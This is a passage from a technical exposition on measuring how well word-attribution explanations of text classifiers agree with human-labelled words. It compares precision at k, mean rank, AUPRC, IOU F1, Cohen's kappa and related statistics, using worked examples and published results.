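**Precision at k** is the share of the top k words that are labelled. It is 0.60 at k = 5 and 1.00 at k = 2, so a reader of only the two strongest highlights would see no false positives. At any k, random scores have an average precision equal to the prevalence, so high precision is hard to reach by chance when only one or two words in a long text are labelled. In the planted-word experiments of Bastings and colleagues, random scores had a precision of 0.06 on short film-review sentences and 0.00 on full-length reviews. A precision of 0.41 on the full-length reviews was therefore far above chance, though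 well below the best method's 0.99.

**Mean rank** is the average depth at which the last labelled word turns up. In the invented review that depth is 9, the position of "dull". Random scores would need an average depth of

L(N + 1) / (L + 1) = 4 · 21 / 5 = 16.8

On the full-length reviews, random scores gave a mean rank of 120 for one planted token and about 161 for two, as this formula predicts for texts of about 240 tokens.

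Mean rank can reveal large misses that precision at k understates. Bastings and colleagues planted pairs of tokens that determined the class of a review only when both were present. For BERT, the gradient norm had a precision of 0.87 and a mean rank of 2, while LIME had a precision of 0.77 and a mean rank of 97. For a recurrent network, gradient times input had a precision of 0.35, against 0.01 for random scores, but its mean rank of 212 was worse than random. It often put one planted token at the top and the other near the bottom, probably because it gives signed scores and the second token's score was negative. A developer reading down the list would have found one token and given up long before reaching the other. The drawback of mean rank is that one badly placed word decides a text's result, and long texts dominate the average.

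**Area under the precision-recall curve** (AUPRC) combines all possible cuts. Moving the cut down the ranking gives a series of pairs of recall and precision, and the area under the resulting curve summarises them. A common version is average precision, which takes the precision at the position of each labelled word and averages these values:

(1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4 + 4/9) / 4 = 0.80

The prevalence, which *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* gives as the area for random scores, is only an approximation. In *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, Bestgen (2015) shows this with a list of five items, two of them relevant. The prevalence is 0.40, but the mean average precision over all ten possible rankings is 0.593. The mean is higher because average precision is computed only at positions that hold a relevant item (here, a labelled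 word), and that item itself counts as a hit.

Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derive a closed formula. For a complete ranking it reduces to

(L − 1)/(N − 1) + (N − L) · H / (N(N − 1))

where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For the invented review the result is 0.31, half as much again as the prevalence of 0.20. Bestgen found that the gap falls below 0.01 once a list has at least 600 items, so it matters for sentences and hardly at all for long documents.

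The following AUPRC results from DeYoung and colleagues show how much the random value varies. The labelled share is that of their validation data.

| Dataset | Tokens per text | Labelled share | Random | Attention | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference (clinical trial reports) | 4,761 | 1.4% | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ (questions about Wikipedia passages) | 3,583 | 7.1% | 0.074 | 0.525 | 0.073 |
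| FEVER (claims to verify) | 327 | 21.6% | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.291 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 16 | 25.6% | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.513 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 28 | 27.1% | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.544 |

LIME's highest score in the table, 0.544 on CoS-E, is below the random value for that dataset, while its 0.291 on FEVER is above the random value for FEVER. The random value for CoS-E is much higher than the 0.35 or so that the formula gives for texts of this length and prevalence. Perhaps the program scored only some of the tokens, such as those of the question, and the labelled tokens were a larger share of these. Whatever the reason, running random scores through the same program is better than relying on a published prevalence.

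Attention's high scores on the two datasets with the longest texts may be an artefact of how software draws the precision-recall curve. If a method gives every word the same score, the only possible cutoff selects the whole text, with a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, π. Some programs add a conventional starting point with a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, and join the two points with a straight line. The area under the line is then (1 + π)/2, which is 0.507 at a prevalence of 1.4% and 0.536 at 7.1%. Attention's scores are close to these values, at 0.506 and 0.525, and in texts of several thousand tokens many of its weights could be practically zero, and so nearly tied. Average precision has no such starting point, and would be 0.014 and 0.071 if all scores were tied.

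**Attribution mass** on labelled words uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order:

mass share = (sum of |score| over labelled words) / (sum of |score| over all words)

Suppose the scores of "tedious", "stale", "wooden" and "dull" are 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.02, and the absolute scores of all 20 words sum to 1. The mass share of these four labelled words is 0.62, while randomly assigning the same scores to the words would give 0.20 on average. A method with the same ranking but nearly equal scores would have the same average precision, but its mass share would be barely above 0.20 and its highlights would look almost uniform to a reader. However, mass share doesn't penalize omissions, so a method that put its whole score on "tedious" would have a share of 1 while missing the other three labelled words. In long texts, hundreds of scores too small for a reader to notice can also add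 up and lower the share.

### Overlap of passages

People often label phrases, and **IOU F1** compares whole passages. IOU, or intersection over union, is the number of words that two passages share divided by the number of words that at least one of them covers. DeYoung and colleagues count a marked passage as a match if its IOU with some labelled passage exceeds 0.5, and they compute F1 from these matches.

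Suppose a person labelled the seven words "you won't find any of them here". A method that marks "won't find any of them" has an IOU of 5/7 = 0.71, which counts as a match. A method that marks only "won't find any" has an IOU of 3/7 = 0.43, which doesn't count, even though all three words are labelled. Unlike token F1, IOU F1 therefore measures whether a method recovers phrases roughly whole. This disadvantages methods that score each word separately, because their highlights tend to be scattered.

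DeYoung and colleagues tested two versions of a model that selects words from a film review and classifies the review from those words alone. The version trained without human rationales had a higher token F1 than the version trained with them (0.322 against 0.285) but a much lower IOU F1 (0.012 against 0.124). Which version agrees better with people depends on whether a reader needs the right words or readable phrases.

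IOU computed over all the marked and labelled words of one text at once equals F1/(2 − F1), so it gives no information beyond F1. In the invented review, IOU is 3/6 = 0.50.

### What current toolkits report

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit that compares eight attribution methods for text classifiers. The toolkit reports token F1, IOU F1 and AUPRC for agreement with human labels, and classes all three as measures of plausibility. It doesn't report kappa, precision at k, mean rank or attribution mass. According to the paper, the widely used library Captum implements 22 attribution methods but only two evaluation measures, infidelity and sensitivity, neither of which uses labelled words.

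In their demonstration on film reviews, SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had the best token F1 at 0.316. The other seven methods scored between 0.293 and 0.297, too close to rank without confidence intervals. The results also lack a random baseline, but DeYoung and colleagues had measured an AUPRC of 0.259 for random scores on film reviews. SHAP's AUPRC was 0.290, and the others' were between 0.245 and 0.256. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different classifiers and may have split and selected the reviews differently. Still, most of these methods may have agreed with the human labels no better than chance.

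*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same three measures, in a study of hate-speech classifiers whose attention serves as the explanation. Its results show why one measure can't replace the others. Training a classifier on the words that any annotator had selected, instead of the words that a majority had selected, raised IOU F1 from 0.141 to 0.495 and token F1 from 0.504 to 0.534, but lowered AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.239. A threshold that marks a large share of the words could explain this, because marking many words can produce a respectable F1 even when the ranking is poor. Publishing the marking rate and the prevalence next to the scores would let readers check this explanation.

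## Cohen's kappa and its relation to precision and recall

F1 rises when a method marks more words, even if it marks them at random. Cohen's kappa removes this effect. The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure how well two judges agree when they sort the same items into categories. In a test of word highlights, the items are the words of a text, and the two sets of judgments are the attribution method's highlights and the reference labels.

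### Observed agreement and chance agreement

Observed agreement is the share of words on which marks and labels agree, which is the same as accuracy. In the invented 20-word film review, the method has 3 hits, 2 false marks and 1 miss, and leaves 14 unlabelled words unmarked:

observed agreement = (3 + 14) / 20 = 0.85

Chance agreement is what one would expect from someone who marks the same number of words at random. With a prevalence π of 0.20 and a marking rate q of 0.25, it is

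chance agreement = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q) = 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65

Five random marks hit one labelled word on average and leave 12 unlabelled words unmarked, which makes 13 agreements out of 20. Kappa is the improvement over chance divided by the largest possible improvement:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = 0.20 / 0.35 = 0.57

Kappa is 1 if the marks and labels coincide and averages 0 for random marking. The method's kappa of 0.57 is therefore 57% of the way from random marking to perfect agreement. If all five marks had missed, kappa would have been −0.29.

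### Kappa as a corrected F1

The same correction works for F1. Let t be the share of all words that are hits, here 3/20. Then F1 is 2t/(π + q), and random marking has an expected F1 of F0 = 2πq/(π + q). Subtracting F0 and dividing by the remaining distance to 1 gives

(F1 − F0) / (1 − F0) = 2(t − πq) / (π + q − 2πq)

To get the same fraction from kappa, note that the share of words neither marked nor labelled is 1 − π − q + t. Observed agreement is therefore 1 − π − q + 2t, and chance agreement is the same expression with πq in place of t. Their difference is 2(t − πq), and 1 minus chance agreement is π + q − 2πq. So

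κ = (F1 − F0) / (1 − F0)

In the example this is (0.67 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) = 0.57.

Warrens (2008), in *On similarity coefficients for 2x2 tables and correction for chance*, proves a more general result. Once the numbers of marked and labelled words are fixed, many measures of agreement, including accuracy and F1 (which statisticians call the Dice coefficient), are linear functions of observed agreement. Warrens lists ten such measures that all become the same statistic after correction for chance. With chance agreement as defined above, that statistic is kappa. An explanation with an accuracy of 0.85 and an F1 of 0.67 therefore gets the same kappa whichever score is corrected. The result does not cover IOU, which is not a linear function of observed agreement.

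If all methods mark the same number of words in a text, then precision, recall, F1 and kappa rank them in the same order, because each measure increases with the number of hits. Choosing kappa over F1 can change a ranking only if the methods mark different numbers of words or the study averages over several texts.

### Corrected precision, corrected recall and Matthews correlation

Precision and recall can be corrected separately. Random marking has an expected precision of π and an expected recall of q, so

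corrected precision = (P − π) / (1 − π) = 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50

corrected recall = (R − q) / (1 − q) = 0.50 / 0.75 = 0.67

Kappa is the harmonic mean of corrected precision and corrected recall, just as F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. If we write P as t/q and R as t/π, corrected precision becomes (t − πq) / (q(1 − π)) and corrected recall becomes (t − πq) / (π(1 − q)). Their harmonic mean is 2(t − πq) divided by the sum of the two denominators, π + q − 2πq.

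The Matthews correlation is the geometric mean of the same two numbers, here √(0.50 · 0.67) = 0.58. It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns of ones and zeros, one for the marks and one for the labels. Delgado and Tibau (2019) give both identities in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*. The harmonic mean of two positive numbers never exceeds their geometric mean, so kappa never exceeds the Matthews correlation for a method that beats chance.

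The two are equal if the method marks the same number of words as the reference. Precision then equals recall, π equals q, and both statistics reduce to (P − π)/(1 − π). This makes some published results easy to convert. For example, the precision of 0.41 that Bastings and colleagues found for the mean of the gradient with one planted word corresponds to a kappa of about 0.37 on short film-review sentences and 0.41 on full-length reviews. The correction is small because a word chosen at random is unlikely to be the planted one.

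Kappa can also give precision and recall different weights. Warrens (2011), in *Chance-corrected measures for 2x2 tables that coincide with weighted kappa*, studies the formula

κ(r) = (t − πq) / (r · q(1 − π) + (1 − r) · π(1 − q))

With r = 1 this is corrected precision, with r = 0 corrected recall, and with r = ½ ordinary kappa. Setting r to 1/(1 + β²) gives the F-beta score corrected for chance. For β = 2, the correction lowers the invented review's score from 0.71 to 0.63.

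### How the length of the text changes kappa

Suppose a method always has 3 hits, 2 false marks and 1 miss, but the text gains words that are neither marked nor labelled.

| Words in the text | Labelled share | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | F1 | F1 of random marking | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 20% | 0.850 | 0.650 | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
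| 200 | 2% | 0.985 | 0.956 | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.66 |

F1 stays the same because its formula doesn't count the added words. Kappa rises because the same three hits are less likely to occur by chance. Marking five words at random would produce 2.5 hits on average in the 8-word text, but only 0.1 in the 200-word text.

Kappa approaches F1 as the text grows. Rearranging the identity above gives the gap between them:

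F1 − κ = F0(1 − F1) / (1 − F0)

Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, point out that kappa approaches F1 as F0, the F1 expected by chance, goes to zero. This happens when both marks and labels are rare. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, gives an example with 227 shared positives and 81 disagreements, where F1 is 0.849. Kappa is 0.675 with 192 shared negatives and almost the same as F1 with about 40,000.

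Kappa therefore depends on which items a study counts. None of the eight function words in the invented review is marked or labelled, and dropping them lowers kappa from 0.57 to 0.47. Keeping all 20 words and also counting the two commas and the full stop raises it from 0.57 to 0.59. Precision, recall and F1 don't change in either case. Two studies of the same method on the same texts can report different kappas if only one of them removes punctuation.

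Dropping the function words prevents a method from earning credit merely for avoiding them. But someone has to choose which words to exclude, and a classifier may rely on a function word, just as the "Posting" and "Host" example suggests it may rely on other words that look irrelevant. Researchers should state which words they exclude, if any, and apply the same rule to every method.

### High agreement with a low kappa

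Statisticians often describe the effect of prevalence as a fall in kappa when one category becomes rare. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives examples with 100 items each. Two raters who agree on 40 positives and 45 negatives have an observed agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.70. If they instead agree on 80 positives and 5 negatives, observed agreement is still 0.85, but kappa is 0.32.

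The two descriptions differ in what they hold constant. In the table of text lengths, the number of errors stayed constant while the text grew, so observed agreement rose. Shankar and Bangdiwala hold observed agreement constant, so the number of errors stays the same while the rare category shrinks. Kappa also falls if a method's error rates stay constant as unlabelled words are added. In the 20-word review, the method finds 75% of the labelled words and wrongly marks 12.5% of the others. At the same rates, a text with 4 labelled and 200 unlabelled words would have 3 hits and 25 false marks, and kappa would be 0.16. Longer texts therefore raise kappa if false marks stay few, but lower it if false marks increase in proportion to length.

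When word highlights show high agreement but low kappa, the low kappa is usually a correct warning, although many authors call the combination a paradox. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), a benchmark of passages in news articles that exploit readers' cognitive biases, provides a recent example. Two annotators judged whether each of 50 articles used the bandwagon effect, an appeal to what many others think. They agreed on 45 articles, but kappa was 0.23. One annotator found the effect in three articles and the other in four, so they had only one article in common. F1 is 2/7 = 0.29, which also shows weak agreement. The observed agreement of 0.90 is high only because neither annotator found the effect in 44 of the articles.

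Swapping the "positive" and "negative" categories changes F1 but not kappa. In Shankar and Bangdiwala's example with a kappa of 0.32, F1 is 0.91 for the common category and 0.40 for the rare one. The lower figure is the relevant one for word-level explanations, because labelled words are usually treated as the positive category and are usually the minority.

### Unequal numbers of marked and labelled words

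Suppose a text of 20 words has 4 labelled words and a method with a perfect ranking marks the top 10. It finds all 4 and marks 6 others. Observed agreement is 14/20 = 0.70, chance agreement is 0.50, and

κ = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

No method could do better with 10 marks. Corrected recall is 1, but corrected precision is only 0.25, and the harmonic mean stays close to the smaller number. The Matthews correlation is somewhat more lenient at 0.50. Delgado and Tibau derive the relation between the two for all cases with no misses, or with no false marks:

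κ = 2M² / (1 + M²)

where M is the Matthews correlation. The difference is at most about 0.13, so switching to the Matthews correlation doesn't remove the ceiling.

In general, the highest possible kappa is

2 · min(π, q) · (1 − max(π, q)) / (π + q − 2πq)

Kappa's ceiling equals 1 only if π = q. For the method with five marks and four labels, it is 0.86. One can divide kappa by its ceiling to try to remove the effect of the cut. The quotient is corrected recall if the method marks more words than are labelled, and corrected precision if it marks fewer. Reporting both corrected rates is more informative than reporting the quotient, which gives only one of them.

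Unequal totals can also raise kappa, which seems to contradict the ceiling. In another pair of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, observed agreement is 0.60 both times, but kappa is 0.17 when the two raters use "positive" 60 times each and 0.24 when one uses it 75 times and the other 45. Unequal totals lower chance agreement, here from 0.52 to 0.475, so the same observed agreement gives a higher kappa. This is called the bias effect, where "bias" means only a difference in totals.

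Two highlighting methods can make the same number of errors and still have different kappas. For example, two methods might each make 3 errors on a text of 20 words, 4 of them labelled, which gives both an observed agreement of 0.85. A method that finds all 4 labelled words and wrongly marks 3 others has a kappa of 0.63, while one that marks only a single labelled word has a kappa of 0.35. F1 ranks them in the same order (0.73 and 0.40), and most readers probably would too, since the second method found only a quarter of the labelled words.

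Some statisticians recommend reporting a bias index and a prevalence index alongside kappa. For marked and labelled words, these are q − π and π + q − 1, where π is the prevalence and q is the marking rate. Reporting π and q directly gives the same information and is easier to read.

### Averages of kappa

Choosing kappa over F1 can change how methods rank across several texts, even if every method marks the same number of words. For example, one text might have 8 words and another 200, with 4 labelled and 4 marked words in each.

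| | Hits in the 8-word text | Hits in the 200-word text | Mean F1 | Mean kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 4 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Method B | 2 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Method B has the higher mean F1, but its kappa in the short text is zero because random marking would also be expected to get two hits there. One more hit adds 0.25 to F1 in either text, but it adds 0.50 to kappa in the short text and about 0.26 in the long one. Mean kappa therefore gives more weight to densely labelled texts, which is questionable because a single word hit or missed by chance affects the score most in short texts.

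Pooling the counts causes a different problem. Suppose one text has 10 words and another has 90, each with 5 labels, and someone marks 5 random words in each. The expected number of hits is 2.5 in the first text and 0.28 in the second. Kappa computed from the pooled counts assumes that the 10 marks could have fallen anywhere in the 100 words, which would give only one expected hit, so this random marking gets a kappa of 0.20. Pooling raises kappa in the same way for any method that marks a larger share of the words in densely labelled texts, including every method that marks as many words in each text as there are labels. Calculating the counts expected by chance separately for each text and then adding them up avoids this problem.

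Kappa is undefined when neither the reference nor the method marks any words in a text, because observed and chance agreement are then both 1 and kappa is 0/0. If only one of them marks no words, kappa is 0.

### The dispute over kappa and F1

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, chose kappa to compare words selected by language models with human rationales. They computed it for each text and averaged the results. They give two reasons for preferring it to F1: F1 has a higher starting level when the share of selected words is closer to one half, and it doesn't take chance into account. The identity shows that these are really one reason, since the starting level is F0, which is exactly what kappa removes. (F0 also keeps rising beyond one half. It equals π if marks and labels are equally numerous.)

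The correction for chance matters when a large share of a text's words are labelled. Brinner and Zarrieß report average F1 scores on film reviews where the number of marked words equals the number of labelled words. The correction lowers the score of the model trained on human rationales from 0.626 to about 0.46, and that of the earlier masking method from 0.423 to about 0.16. The masking method's F1 is two thirds of the trained model's, but its improvement over chance is only about a third as large.

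In *The Problem with Kappa*, Powers (2012) argues against F1 using a model of a system that determines the answer correctly in 15% of cases and guesses in the rest. If half the items and half the guesses are positive, the system's F1 is 0.575, compared with 0.50 for pure guessing. If 80% of the items and 80% of the guesses are positive, its F1 is 0.83, compared with 0.80 for pure guessing. Kappa is 0.15 in both cases. But kappa falls to 0.08 if 80% of the items are positive and the system mostly guesses "negative", although it still determines the answer in 15% of cases. In this model, kappa therefore measures skill properly only if the number of items the system labels positive roughly matches the number that are positive.

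The main argument for F1 over kappa is that kappa requires a count of true negatives, which may not exist. Hripcsak and Rothschild note that studies in which people mark phrases usually have no well-defined number of negative cases. A 20-word sentence contains 210 possible phrases, and an annotator who highlights one hasn't considered and rejected the other 209. *Appendix F* of the manual for GATE, a text-annotation toolkit, likewise advises that kappa doesn't apply to marking the names of people and places. F1 doesn't need a count of true negatives. It also has a direct meaning for two annotators, as the chance that an item marked by one of them, drawn at random from all their marks, was also marked by the other.

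Fettach and De Bie follow this reasoning and report F1 for the passages that annotators marked, although they had already split the articles into words and could have counted the unmarked words. Marcheggiani and Sebastiani (2015), in *On the Effects of Low-Quality Training Data on Information Extraction*, reach the opposite conclusion in a study of radiology reports. They count every word, and every gap or punctuation mark between words, as a separate item. This lets them compute kappa, which was 0.742 between two radiologists. They agree that F1 would be the only choice if the items were whole phrases. In the invented review, also counting the 19 gaps between words as items would raise kappa from 0.57 to 0.62.

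The objection is weaker for attribution methods than for human annotators. An attribution method scores every word, so each unmarked word is one it ranked below the cut. The number of negatives is therefore known, apart from the question of whether to count function words and punctuation. People may still label whole phrases, so the labels of neighbouring words aren't independent. This doesn't shift the zero point of kappa, because moving a marked passage to a random position (wrapping round at the end of the text) gives the same expected number of hits as scattering its words at random. But the hits then come in clusters, so a high kappa on one text is weaker evidence than it seems.

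The choice between kappa and F1 often makes little numerical difference. Passages that exploit the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim seem true, cover about 13% of the words in Fettach and De Bie's articles, and the annotators' F1 was 0.62. If each annotator marked about that share, kappa would be 0.56. For hindsight bias, which covers less than 1% of the words, F1 and kappa would both be 0.33. The choice therefore matters little when labels are rare. With dense labels, F1 is misleading without its random baseline, and kappa is the better single number as long as researchers state which words they counted.

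### Cases where a worse classifier gets a higher kappa

A more serious objection, from Delgado and Tibau, is that kappa can rise while a classifier gets worse. One of their examples has 1 true positive, 5 false positives and 1 true negative. As the number of false negatives grows from 10 to 100, the Matthews correlation falls from −0.74 to −0.82, as it should, but kappa rises from −0.62 to −0.10. They conclude that kappa should not generally be used to compare classifiers.

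For two categories, however, this happens only below zero. Written with counts,

κ = 2(TP · TN − FP · FN) / ((TP + FP)(FP + TN) + (TP + FN)(FN + TN))

Adding a miss lowers the numerator, or leaves it unchanged if there are no false marks, and always raises the denominator. If the numerator is positive, kappa therefore falls. The same holds for adding a false mark. If the numerator is negative, a larger denominator moves kappa up towards zero, which produces the anomaly. The example is also unlike ordinary highlights, because nearly all of its items are positive.

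Negative kappas occur in tests of attribution methods, for instance when the signs of the scores are reversed or the labeled words are reasons for a different class. When labels are rare, negative kappas are all close to zero. In the 200-word text, a method that marks five words and gets no hits has a kappa of −0.02. It makes sense to report that such a method did worse than chance, but ranking several such methods by kappa is pointless.

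### Alternatives to kappa

Other agreement statistics use the same formula with a different definition of chance agreement.

**PABAK**, the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, sets chance agreement to ½ whatever the totals, so it is simply twice the observed agreement minus 1.

**Gwet's AC1** sets chance agreement to 2p(1 − p), where p is the average of the marking rate and the prevalence. This value is at most ½ and approaches zero when marks and labels are rare, whereas kappa's chance agreement approaches 1.

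**Scott's pi** also uses the average p, but sets chance agreement to p² + (1 − p)². It assumes that both judges say "yes" at the same underlying rate. Warrens shows that pi never exceeds kappa.

**Krippendorff's alpha** extends pi to any number of judges and to missing judgments, and adds a small correction for sample size. With two judges and many items, alpha and pi are nearly identical.

The next table applies three of these to the texts with 3 hits, 2 false marks and 1 miss. The rows for random marking use the expected numbers of hits and errors for five random marks.

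| Words in the text | Marking | Kappa | Alpha | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Method | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 8 | Random | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 20 | Method | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 20 | Random | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 200 | Method | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 200 | Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

PABAK and AC1 are unsuitable for sparse highlights. In the 200-word text, random marking has an AC1 of 0.95, and a method that marks nothing gets 0.98. One of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples is equivalent to a 100-word text in which a method marks five words and the reference labels five others. Kappa is −0.05, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.89. They count the high value in AC1's favour because it is close to the observed agreement of 0.90. That may be reasonable for two doctors who both call the same 90 of 100 patients healthy, because agreeing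 that a patient is healthy is useful, but it isn't useful to agree that a word such as "the" is unimportant.

AC1 remains in use. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report it next to kappa for two researchers who checked 100 machine-written summaries of social media posts. The researchers agreed on the factuality of 92 summaries, with a kappa of 0.29 and an AC1 of 0.91. Rowe and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the rarity of errors and regard AC1 as the more robust statistic. But the published numbers imply that the researchers agreed on only two of the ten summaries that at least one of them considered unfactual. AC1 fairly describes how often the researchers agreed overall, while kappa shows how poorly they agreed about errors. Tests of highlights need the kind of information kappa gives, because they are concerned with the rare category.

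Alpha works well for measuring agreement among several annotators, some of whom may have skipped texts. It is less suitable for comparing a method with labels, because it counts a difference between the number of words marked and the number labelled as additional disagreement. If 4 of 20 words are labelled and someone marks 10 at random, kappa averages zero, while alpha averages −0.07 and pi −0.10. If the 10 marks come from a perfect ranking, kappa is 0.40 and alpha is 0.36. The researcher often sets the number of marks, so there is no reason to penalise the method for it a second time.

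### The verbal scale

In 1977, Landis and Koch suggested names for ranges of kappa: slight up to 0.20, fair up to 0.40, moderate up to 0.60, substantial up to 0.80 and almost perfect above that. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary, but the names became popular. Brandl and Eberle, for example, describe values between 0.4 and 0.6 as moderate agreement.

The scale's labels mean very little as judgments of the quality of word highlights, because kappa depends on the length of the text, the cutoff and the treatment of punctuation. With the same hits and errors, agreement is "fair" in the 8-word text, "moderate" in the 20-word text and "substantial" in the 200-word text. Even a perfect ranking of the words is only "fair" when the top 10 are highlighted instead of the top 4.

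Comparisons within the same set of texts are more useful. Kappa is zero for random marking, and the formula for its ceiling gives the highest kappa a perfect ranking could reach with the chosen number of marks. Agreement between people provides another reference point. In the climate-related texts that Brandl and Eberle had annotated, pairs of people reached an average kappa of 0.36, so a method with a kappa of 0.35 would agree with a person about as well as another person does, even though 0.35 counts as only "fair" on the scale. Fettach and De Bie similarly treat agreement between their trained annotators as a practical ceiling. The best language model they tested had an F1 of 0.22 for locating manipulative passages, which is poor compared with the annotators' 0.50.

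### Two equal judges or a method and a reference

Kappa was designed for two judges of equal standing, and it stays the same if they swap places. A test of an attribution method has a reference on one side and the thing being tested on the other. Statisticians distinguish these situations as reliability and validity. Powers argues that none of the symmetric kappas made for human raters suits the evaluation of classifiers, and recommends a measure called informedness instead:

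informedness = recall − share of unlabelled words that are marked

In the invented review, informedness (recall minus the false positive rate) is 0.75 − 0.125 = 0.625. It doesn't change with prevalence if the two rates stay the same. This helps when comparing texts with different shares of labelled words, but it is a drawback when judging highlights. In the text with 4 labelled and 200 unlabelled words, the method with 3 hits and 25 false marks still has an informedness of 0.625, although nearly nine in ten of its highlights are wrong. Kappa, at 0.16, better describes what a reader would see.

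Kappa and F1 both stay the same if marks and labels swap places, so symmetry alone is no reason to prefer F1. The more important consequence of kappa's symmetry is that ordinary kappa gives false marks and misses equal weight, an assumption Warrens suspects many users don't know they are making. A developer who is searching for spurious cues and can tolerate some irrelevant highlights could use the weighted version κ(r) with a small r, or look at corrected recall.

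In one way, kappa suits comparing an attribution method with a reference better than its original purpose, comparing two human judges. Its correction for chance treats each side's totals as fixed. Critics question this for human judges, since a doctor doesn't decide in advance how many patients to call ill. But a method that marks the top five words always makes five marks, and the reference labels are fixed too. Shuffling the five marks over the text is therefore a realistic model of a method without any information, and its average agreement with the reference is exactly the chance agreement that kappa subtracts.

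Kappa doesn't account for possible errors in the reference labels. A disagreement between two equal judges shows only that at least one of them is wrong, but when a method is compared with a reference, every disagreement counts against the method. If an annotator overlooks "stale" and the method marks it, kappa falls just as it would if the method had marked an irrelevant word like "hour".

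## Labels marked by people

When people supply the reference labels, a mismatch with the attribution method can come from the instructions they followed, careless work, or the way researchers merged several people's answers.

### Instructions for annotators

Researchers can show annotators the correct class or let them choose a class first. Brandl and Eberle used film-review labels collected both ways. For one set, crowd workers classified each sentence and then selected the words that supported their choice. Brandl and Eberle kept only the selections of workers who had chosen the correct class, so confusing sentences ended up with fewer annotators. For the other set, two annotators with linguistic training saw the correct class and selected words that supported it. Showing the class keeps every annotator's selections, but it makes people justify a class they might not have chosen. Someone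 who must defend "negative" for a review that seemed mild may select words that only weakly support it, and an explanation method that ignores those words loses recall.

Annotators may stop once they have selected enough words to justify the class, or they may have to find every relevant word. Suppose 20 words in a review support the class "negative", and a method marks 10 words, 8 of them among the 20. If an annotator labels all 20, precision is 0.8 and recall is 0.4. If the annotator stops after a random 5 of the 20, the method will have marked 2 of those 5 on average, so precision falls to 0.2 while recall stays at 0.4. Recall becomes noisier, however, and it rises if annotators select the most striking words first and the method ranks the same words highest.

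DeYoung and colleagues hired people to label all the evidence in some of the ERASER texts. Film reviews in the ordinary validation set had about 7.6 labelled passages each, averaging 6.6 tokens, while the 50 exhaustively labelled reviews had about 11.8 each, averaging 12.8 tokens. The labelled share of the text was 7.45% in the ordinary set and 19.10% in the exhaustive one, so even marking words at random would have more than twice the precision on the exhaustive labels. For reports of clinical trials, the share rose from 1.38% to 4.47%.

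Whether annotators label single words or whole passages affects precision and recall in opposite directions. Suppose a method marks "won't", "find" and "here" in "you won't find any of them here". If an annotator labels the whole passage, precision is 1 and recall is 3/7 = 0.43. If the annotator labels only "won't" and "find", precision is 2/3 = 0.67 and recall is 1.

Khaleel and colleagues object that ERASER and e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, label only clauses or phrases and so can't be used to measure performance on words precisely. The criticism is fair for BoolQ, where the average labelled passage has 107 tokens, and for FEVER, where it has 28. But the average in e-SNLI is 1.6 tokens, so most of its labels are single words or pairs.

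Some instructions prevent annotators from marking part of the text. The e-SNLI annotators judged whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For pairs with neither relation, they could select words only in the second sentence. Any word that an explanation marks in the first sentence of such a pair therefore counts as a false positive, even if the classifier relied on it.

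### An experiment with seven instructions

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, measured how much the wording of instructions matters. They showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, 100 unambiguous film-review sentences, each with its correct class. Three workers labelled each sentence under each of seven instructions. Four of these were vague and asked for "words" or "parts" that "support" the sentiment or are "critical for predicting" it. Two added examples of either single words or whole phrases to one of the vague instructions. The last asked for words whose removal would make the worker less confident of the sentiment.

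Chiang and Lee then scored five attribution methods, applied to a BERT classifier, against each set of labels. The table shows the share of words that workers labelled, the share of labelled words that were stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is"), and the kappas of four of the methods. Occlusion here replaces a word with a mask token and measures the change in the classifier's output.

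| Instruction | Labelled | Stop words | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support | 36% | 21% | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Words critical for predicting | 29% | 17% | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Parts that support | 32% | 24% | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Parts critical for predicting | 38% | 27% | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 10% | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
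| Parts that support, word examples | 36% | 24% | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Parts that support, phrase examples | 45% | 28% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

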